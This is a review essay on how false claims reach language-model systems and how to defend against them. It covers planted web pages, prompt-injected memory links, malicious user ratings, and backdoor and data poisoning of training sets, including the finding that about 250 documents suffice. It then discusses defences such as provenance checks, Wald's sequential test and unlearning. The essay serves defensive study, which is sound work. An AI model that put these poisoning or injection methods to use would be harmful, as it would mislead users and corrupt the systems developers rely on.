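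Finding such claims may not take long. If each attempt has an independent probability $f$ of getting through, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-f)^k.$$

With $f$ at 5%, 14 attempts give a 51% chance of success and 45 give 90%. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which real ones aren't. A verifier that has learned where the Eiffel Tower is will reject "Rome" in almost any wording, while one with no information about the bakery on Mill Street may accept the wrong closing day on the first attempt. Attackers should therefore succeed most often with new or obscure subjects. Knowing how a check works also helps them, as Metales and Grabenheinrich found when they screened falsehoods against the prior-conflict check in advance.

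### Public web pages

Publishing a web page requires no access to the model. BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain posted a page on his little-visited website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, based on a contest he had made up. Within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, as he explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Because the delay was so short, the page almost certainly reached their answers through search, not through a change to either model's weights.

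Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, then published a page about a later contest that she had supposedly won, but the chatbot she was trying to fool still named Germain. He thinks this was mainly because more pages repeated his claim, including his own BBC article, which said it was false. A system that counts matching pages may therefore treat an exposé as support.

Other falsehoods have reached users the same way. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that coordinated posters once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to say that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, describes a test in which the company Podqi asked chatbots about some 151 brands. Fake or otherwise risky shops appeared in 4% of Gemini's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 15% of Perplexity's, most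 often for smaller brands. This fits the expectation that obscure subjects are easier targets, though the test doesn't show that the shops' owners set out to fool chatbots.

It isn't always possible to tell whether a planted claim reached a model's weights. In early 2024, researchers led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström at the University of Gothenburg published two blog posts and two spoof papers about an invented eye condition called bixonimania. At least one of the papers included a statement that it was entirely made up. By April, Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT were treating the condition as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The chatbots could have learned about it in training or found the pages by searching, and their answers aren't enough to tell which.

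One defence is to require agreement among sources that different people control, since counting pages or web addresses is not enough. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) examined the pages that three research agents retrieved when searching the web to write reports. Between 16.7% and 23.4% came from platforms where users supply the content, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, and Reddit alone accounted for more than half of those. One agent, STORM, retrieved 28 pages per question, so roughly five to seven would come from such platforms. One person with several accounts could have written on all of them.

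Bayes' rule supports this defence, and Notopoulos's failure suggests that a claim on a single page can lose to a better-supported one, though in that case the better-supported claim was also false. But it is hard to find out who controls an account or a website. Scoring sources by how often they agree doesn't help if the attacker's pages outnumber the honest ones.

A source's origins and publishing history can expose a hurried influence operation. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a website for a fake American think tank that published about a hundred reports in nine days, 73 of them within two days and none with an author's name. Nick Cleveland-Stout, a researcher at the Quincy Institute, found that an advertising firm had created it with nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government. The site was meant to make chatbots argue Israel's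 case, but there is no evidence yet of how far their answers changed. Records of when the site started, how fast it published and who wrote for it would have given good reason to distrust it, though a more patient attacker could publish slowly under invented names.

Fact-checking systems that split a claim into parts have some protection against planted pages. *Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a story that Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. Pages that repeat the story don't help the attacker much when the system searches for its original publisher, because that search leads to Scoopertino, a satirical website.

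He and Li's team then built an attack that plants evidence about each part of a claim. The attacker first submits the claim to the fact-checker, then uses the explanation that comes with the verdict to decide which evidence to contradict. Against two leading systems, the attack's success rate was 8.9% to 21.2% higher than that of the best earlier attack, and it needed at most an eighth as many planted documents to match the earlier attack's results. Using the explanations raised the success rate by up to 12.4%, so explanations meant for readers also help attackers. The researchers put their documents directly into the collections that the systems searched, so they didn't test how hard it is to get a page into such a collection.

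A developer who had tested these systems only with the earlier attack would have overestimated their safety. *Fact2Fiction* shows that tests give a more realistic estimate when they use claims and documents chosen to defeat the verifier. Such tests only measure the weakness, however, and the defences tested in the paper against the new attack did not work.

### Conversations and stored memory

Attackers can have a longer-lasting effect on an assistant with a permanent memory, but they first have to get their text into a user's conversation. Microsoft (2026) described companies that had put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a request for a summary already filled in, along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft's researchers reviewed links in emails over 60 days and found 50 such requests from 31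 companies, in fields that included health and finance. All 31 were real businesses promoting themselves.

Those figures count attempts. Success varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft doesn't report how many memories changed. A successful attempt would change one user's stored memory, not the model's weights. It could still do a lot of damage, because an entry that describes a source as trustworthy affects how the assistant treats every later claim from that source. Microsoft points out that an assistant that trusts a company's site might also trust comments that strangers leave there.

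Microsoft's defences include filters for known attack patterns, a separation between the user's instructions and outside content, continuous monitoring, and a page where users can inspect and delete memories. Microsoft reports that several earlier attacks no longer work on its Copilot assistant, but it doesn't give success rates before and after the changes. Separating instructions from outside content should help against commands hidden in a document, but it is less likely to help against a prefilled request, which puts an outside company's words where the user's own would be.

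Recording where requests come from might close that gap, because the assistant could ask the user before saving anything requested through a link. Microsoft did not report a test of this. Deletion has better support, since the entries that Park and colleagues retired in their experiment never came back on the next turn. But users have to notice a false entry before they can delete it, and Microsoft warns that many won't.

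### User ratings

Many chatbots ask users to rate answers with a thumbs up or down, and developers may train later versions on the ratings. This training affects every user, whereas a false entry in memory affects only one. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Choshen and colleagues, July 2025, later revised) tested whether one ordinary user could plant a fact this way.

Ordinary users can't write the answers that go into training, but they can ask the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and then approve only the false one. Training makes approved answers more likely, and this can carry over to conversations where nobody asked for a random choice.

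In the main experiment, the researchers tried to make Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, treat an invented animal called a wag as real. They trained it on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them malicious. In a separate test, they let the attacker write the rated answers as well as the ratings.

| Attacker | False answer chosen in multiple-choice questions | False answer given to open questions |
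|---|---|---|
| Privileged access | 97% | 93% |
| Ordinary user, 200 of 2,000 ratings | 51–65% (5% before the attack) | Almost no change |
| Ordinary user, 5,000 of 10,000 ratings | Not reported | 16% |

The first row describes an insider or an intruder. When an ordinary user carried out the attack, it changed the model's choice between two statements far more than what the model said unprompted. People mostly ask open questions, so at realistic numbers of ratings they would seldom see the planted animal. But a verifier chooses between two options when it decides whether a claim is true or false, so a model trained this way might approve a false claim that it would never state unprompted.

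The attack worked better on behaviour the model already knew. When the researchers used it to promote an insecure way of writing a piece of code, the model wrote the insecure version in 60% of open-ended tasks. With another common training method, however, the false answer appeared in only about 11% of multiple-choice questions and 5% of open answers. These effects look much weaker than the main results, although Hilel and colleagues call them comparable.

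General tests don't reveal the damage. On a broad test of knowledge, the model's score fell from 63.2% to 62.9% after the privileged attack and stayed at around 60% in the ordinary-user tests. To find a planted fact, a developer would need to ask the model about it, which means guessing what an attacker might want to plant.

Adding honest ratings weakens the attack only slightly. In a test with fake financial headlines, 1,000 malicious ratings made the model choose the false headline 85% of the time when mixed with 2,000 honest ratings, and 73% of the time when mixed with 10,000. The honest ratings were about other subjects, so they did little to counter the false headlines.

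This suggests limiting how many ratings each account can contribute. The effect on the headlines became statistically significant at about 100 malicious ratings, so with a limit of ten per account, an attacker would need about ten accounts. That would be inconvenient but would be unlikely to stop an organised group. The support for a limit is also indirect, because Hilel and colleagues did not test any defence. Developers could also record provenance by keeping the conversation that led to each rated answer, and discard ratings where the user had supplied the answer in the question.

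### Training data

Writing directly into a developer's training data requires the most access, but the attacker may need to add very little text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 documents through the training data, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase and behave normally otherwise.

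The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the number of documents predicted success far better than their share of the text. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they gave finished models further training, where increasing the harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

The experiments taught models to react to a trigger, not to believe a claim, so they do not show that 250 documents are enough to plant a false fact. Slocum and colleagues typically needed thousands of documents to implant a false belief, though they used a different kind of training and a different measure of success. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the behaviour survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German,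 further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

The share may have mattered so little because ordinary pages don't contain the trigger phrase, so adding more of them doesn't teach the model to expect anything other than gibberish after it. Similarly, a larger collection will have more pages that compete with a falsehood about the Eiffel Tower, but still hardly any that compete with one about the bakery on Mill Street. If this explanation is right, obscure falsehoods will not become harder to plant as training collections grow. None of these experiments tested that directly.

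An outsider can also reach training data through the comment sections of ordinary websites. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how many planted comments would survive the steps between a web page and a training collection. They simulated the process on stored copies of pages, without posting anything on real sites. Starting with a million pages, their estimates work out as follows:

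| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes simple rules on length, repetition and so on | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| The page passes the language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

About 0.13% of pages could therefore carry a planted comment into training, which is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, the open training collection whose filters the researchers used. They calculate that an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would have to try posting on between 100,000 and a million pages, which is feasible with automated posting. The 0.13% figure may be too high, because some sites have protections against automated posting that the stored copies don't show. Planted advertisements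 failed because their text never appeared in the part of the page that the collecting program saves.

Graf and colleagues then trained small models on text that favoured one company over another, such as Citroen over Renault. When this text made up 0.1% of the training data, a model with 1.3 billion weights preferred the favoured company 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After both were trained on ordinary assistant conversations, the rates were 54.0% for the biased model and 51.3% for the clean one. Larger models lost more of the bias than smaller ones. Assistant training may therefore remove much of the bias a model has picked up from web text, but a model that keeps learning from new pages after its release may not get this correction unless its developer repeats the training after each update.

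Filters that judge whole documents offer little protection against a false comment below a good article. Graf and colleagues suggest stripping out comments or filtering them separately, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing successive copies of a page to find newly added text. All three rely on provenance, meaning who wrote a passage and when. Websites could help by requiring accounts and limiting how often each one can post. These proposals are sensible, but the researchers did not test them. They did examine another common step, in which a language model rewrites web text before training. Rewriting removed gibberish but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims.

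A limit on the number of documents that any one source can contribute about a single subject would fit Souly and colleagues' result better than a limit on the source's share of the training text. For the largest model in their experiments, a limit of 0.01% of the training text would allow each source 26 million tokens, about 60 times as many as the 250 documents contained. Under a document limit, an attacker could still spread the documents over many websites.

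## Holding a claim back until more evidence arrives

Better filters and limits on sources should reduce the number of planted claims, but a verifier will still receive many claims, planted or honest, that it can't settle when they arrive. It can hold these back, which means the system stores them where they are easy to delete, mentions them with a caveat when a user asks, and trains the model on them only after more evidence arrives.

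### What to keep with the claim

Suppose the only evidence that the bakery on Mill Street is closed on Mondays is a listing in a shop directory. The system could save the claim with a link to the listing, its date, a rough probability that the claim is true, and a date for checking again. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives an example of such a record for an agent's memory, in which each entry has a source, a confidence level and an expiry date. The system can quarantine an entry if its record of origin is broken.

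The date matters because a genuine source can go out of date. *TRACE* (2026), a memory design for multi-agent systems, gives the example of a booking confirmation, which remains authentic after somebody cancels the booking. Similarly, the announcement of Alex Chriss's appointment as chief executive of PayPal is still genuine but out of date.

Warning labels, which did little in training text, may work better on stored notes. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) tested such labels on six current models, each acting as an office assistant over 60 simulated sessions. The models read emails and other documents, saved details such as a supplier's bank account, and used them to handle later requests. With no protection, details planted in some of the documents led to a wrong action 2% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. Labelling outside information as untrusted cut this to 0–1% for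 four models, but only to 15% and 67% for the other two.

The protection became reliable when the software around the model enforced the labels, blocking any payment or data transfer based on untrusted memory until the user confirmed it. Planted details then succeeded only when the simulated user approved a bad request. Some models were also more cautious when the stakes were higher. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 could see the labels and had only untrusted entries to rely on, it never used one to make a payment or send data, but it used them in 74 of 156 drafts.

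### When there is enough evidence

A system that waits also needs a rule for when to stop. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, devised a test that adds up evidence as it arrives and ends as soon as the total is decisive. For a claim $C$ and reports $r_1, \dots, r_n$, the total is

$$\Lambda_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \frac{P(r_i \mid C, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})}{P(r_i \mid \text{not } C, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})}.$$

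Each term is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so positive terms support the claim and negative ones count against it. The developer chooses $\alpha$, the share of true claims the test may reject, and $\beta$, the share of false claims it may accept. According to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential analysis*, the test should accept the claim when the total reaches $\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta}$, reject it when the total falls to $\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta}$, and otherwise wait for more evidence. With $\alpha$ at 20% and $\beta$ at 5%, the test accepts the claim at $\ln 16$, or about 2.77, and rejects it at about −1.56.

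Take the rumour about the mayor's resignation again, which a local news site working alone carries 80% of the time if it is true and 20% if it is false. One report contributes $\ln 4$, or 1.39, which is halfway to acceptance. What happens next depends on the second site:

| Second site | Adds | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the story independently | 1.39 | 2.77 | Accept |
| Reports it, but copies the first site half the time | 0.41 | 1.79 | Wait |
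| Reports it, and always copies the first site | 0 | 1.39 | Wait |
| Works independently and doesn't report it | −1.39 | 0 | Wait |

A perfect copy adds nothing to the total. If a system counts the copy as independent evidence, it will accept 20% of false rumours. *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (2026) uses the same kind of sum to check agents' decisions, and evaluates each new step in light of the earlier ones.

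With independent sites, the test accepts 94% of true rumours and 5.9% of false ones, after consulting 2.9 sites on average. The 5.9% is slightly above the target because the evidence arrives in steps, and Wald's thresholds are exact only when it accumulates smoothly. A majority vote among five sites has almost the same error rates but uses all five every time. No test with the same error rates as Wald's needs fewer observations on average.

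The thresholds don't depend on how common false claims are. If only one in ten such rumours is true, the two reports that reach $\ln 16$ raise the probability to 64%, and it would take four reports to get above 95%.

Continuing to search until the results look favourable is much less safe. A system that accepts the rumour as soon as the sites that carry it outnumber those that don't will, given enough sites, accept a quarter of false rumours. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that a test designed for a fixed number of checks loses its error guarantee if the reviewer can stop at any time, while a suitable sequential test keeps it. The evidence must still be independent. *ConSol* (2025) applies Wald's test to a single model's repeated answers, which saves computation, but a model that leans towards a wrong answer would soon pass the threshold for accepting it.

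### Undoing a mistake

A claim that passes the test can still be false, so it matters how easily the developer can remove it later.

| Where the claim is | How to undo it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Document collection | Delete or correct the document | Copies survive in indexes, caches and summaries |
| Agent's memory | Delete the entry | Later notes repeat the claim without its source |
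| Separate adapter | Remove the adapter | Everything else in the adapter goes too |
| Core weights | Restore an older version, retrain, or train the model to forget | The model loses later learning, the cost is high, or traces remain |

In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey of research up to August 2026, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) distinguish between deleting a record, stopping a model from giving an answer, and removing the record's influence. They conclude that testing a model alone can't establish that information is gone from the whole system, because a stored copy can reintroduce it. Motwani found that withdrawing a bad source worked only if the agent's notes had kept the record of that source.

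Adapters are easy to remove as long as they remain separate from the main weights. O'Neill and colleagues usually merged each new fact's adapter into the model before training the next. When they instead kept twenty adapters separate and active together, the model correctly answered 44.4% of the harder questions about earlier facts, slightly less than the 45.6% with merging. But each adapter had trained with the earlier ones in place, so removing an early one might disturb the rest. The researchers did not test this.

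Once a fact is in the core weights, the model may stop giving it as an answer without losing it. When O'Neill and colleagues taught twenty facts as repeated sentences, they found 54 cases in which the finished model failed every question about an earlier fact. In the median case, a sentence stating that fact still kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained in the original training. Most wrong answers contained something from a later fact, so newer facts seem to have interfered with recall of older ones without erasing them.

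This evidence is indirect, because the researchers looked at one sentence per fact and did not try to recover the answers. It still means that a developer can't confirm a falsehood is gone just by asking the model about it. Writing twenty facts to the weights using varied examples also lowered the model's score on a small set of unrelated questions and tasks from 81.0% to 62.3%.

Deliberately removing knowledge from a model, called unlearning, has similar problems. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that others have often recovered knowledge that a model had supposedly forgotten. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) tried to forecast such recoveries, but its predictions for individual facts were barely better than chance. Targeted edits may be easier to reverse. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which masking under 10% of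 the edited weights reversed over 70% of edits made with ROME and MEMIT. On present evidence, though, an unsettled claim belongs in a document store or memory, and the core weights should be the last place to store it.

### Accepting one fact means revising others

When the claim about Enrique Lores passes, adding it to a document store isn't enough. The store may still name Alex Chriss as PayPal's chief executive, and a later search could find either entry. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge*, built a system called ERASE that makes these changes whenever a new document arrives:

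1. It finds stored facts that resemble the document.
2. A language model decides whether the document supports, contradicts or doesn't affect each one.
3. The system records the date on which a contradicted fact became false, or rewrites it into a true statement if the document and the remaining facts allow.
4. It adds the document's new facts.

In tests on news articles and simulated conversations, ERASE was generally more accurate than ordinary retrieval, by 7 to 13 percentage points with one model and 6 to 10 with another. It was weaker on indirect consequences. If Bob leaves Microsoft for Google, Jane at Microsoft is no longer his colleague, even if nobody mentions her. On questions whose answers had changed through one such inference, Mixtral, an open model, scored 20.1% with ERASE and 20.9% with ordinary retrieval. Li and colleagues found that ERASE often failed to retrieve all the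 facts that needed changing. The models are old, and newer ones would probably do better.

ERASE treats every new document as true, so a false announcement about PayPal would make it mark a correct entry as false. Li and colleagues warn that false facts could spread through the store this way. The dated history makes a wrong mark easy to reverse, but a wrong rewrite is harder to reverse because it replaces the old entry. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) adds new entries without overwriting old ones, and *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026) saves earlier versions before substantial revisions.

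While a claim is on hold, a system could list the entries it would change without editing them yet. This would save work if the claim turned out to be false. In one test, adding new text with ERASE took about 42,000 tokens, while answering a question took 1,700.

### Moving facts into the weights

Three recent systems decide how to move new material into a model's weights, or whether to keep a change once the model has made it, but none checks whether the material is true.

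*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose blocks of weights update at different speeds. Before a fast block changes, the system adds new weights to a slower block and trains them to preserve what the model has recently learned. The training rewards output that resembles the earlier model's in meaning and wording, so it would preserve false beliefs as faithfully as true ones.

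In a second stage, called dreaming, the model writes practice texts about the new material. The system trains separate copies of the model on some of these texts and rewards the texts that improve a copy's performance on a task. After learning from 200 passages, the model answered 46.2% of questions about them without seeing the text, compared with 36.2% without dreaming and 32.0% with ordinary fine-tuning. *Can an LLM dream?* (2026) describes the benefit of the sleep phase as better retention. The correct answers in that test came from the passages, so dreaming would reward the model for learning any errors they contained.

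Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, train a model to choose which of its own layers to update for each new passage. The reward is

$$r = u - \lambda f,$$

where $u$ measures how well the model learned the new passage, $f$ how much it forgot of earlier ones, and $\lambda$ how heavily forgetting counts. When no questions are available, $u$ is simply the rise in the log-probability of the passage, which a false passage can produce just as well.

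After learning 100 passages, the model correctly answered 20.5% of questions about the earlier ones. A version of SEAL, an earlier system in which a model writes its own training material, scored 1.3%. Both scores were below the 28.2% that the untrained model got on the same questions. When tested on each passage right after learning it, the model trained with the better method scored 35.4%.

*STABLE* sets a limit on how much damage an update can do. It shrinks updates that exceed the limit, only as far as necessary, or rejects them. It measures damage in one of three ways: lost accuracy on earlier questions, lost confidence, or the overall change in the model's output. Hoy and Celik tested this on sequences of eight updates and found that the accuracy measure worked best. They acknowledge that a strict limit can reject an update that would have helped overall.

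The earlier questions in that test come from updates the model has already accepted. If one of those updates was false, a later correction would lower the model's score on the old question, and *STABLE* would count the improvement as damage. It could therefore reject the correction and keep the error.

*Qwen-Planner-Agent*, which stores its knowledge in memory, keeps new information as a record of a particular event until a staged process finds it useful and sufficiently trustworthy. No text can raise its own trust level. The weight-updating systems could apply a similar check before each update, as long as it used evidence from outside the model.

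### What waiting costs

Holding a claim back can leave the model giving outdated answers. While the claim about Lores is on hold, the model keeps naming Chriss. Adding a note about the unconfirmed announcement reduces the harm, but someone who needs a definite answer still has to check.

Let $p$ be the probability that a held claim is true, $L$ the harm of accepting it if it is false, and $c$ the harm per day of not using it if it is true. If an answer will arrive in $D$ days, waiting is worthwhile when

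$$(1-p)L > p\,c\,D.$$

If a claim is 80% likely to be true, holding it back for a week is worthwhile only if accepting a falsehood would be more than 28 times as harmful as going a day without the truth. That is plausible for a drug dose but not for a bakery's closing day.

Holding back outside information also takes up users' time. With no attacker present and no labels, the assistant correctly completed between 89% and 100% of requests without asking the user, depending on the model. Motwani's enforced labels reduced this to 86% for every model. Each legitimate outside fact required one exchange with the user, after which the system treated the fact as the user's own. Labels without enforcement caused a larger drop for some models, up to 30 points. This was partly because the software merged trusted and untrusted notes, so the user's own answers inherited the untrusted label and expired.

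Held claims also accumulate. If a system holds back 500 claims a day for an average of 20 days, it has 10,000 waiting at any time, and each may need several searches. If 50 of each day's claims never get an answer and the system never deletes them, the backlog grows by about 18,000 a year. Rechecking accepted entries leaves fewer checks for held claims. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) studies agents that can make only a limited number of checks and whose notes stay in memory after a newer record has replaced the source. The agent discovers the change only if it checks that note.

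An expiry date limits the backlog but deletes true claims along with false ones. In Motwani's test, untrusted entries expired after 20 sessions. Three models that never lost a needed detail without protection lacked one for 1% to 4% of requests with it. Expiry shouldn't count as evidence that a claim is false.

Some claims, such as one customer's report that the bakery ran out of rye bread last Tuesday, will never get a second source. The system can still record that a customer reported this, with the date, which is accurate even if the customer was mistaken. That record should stay in memory or a document store, because training on it might teach the model that the bread ran out but not that only one customer had reported it.
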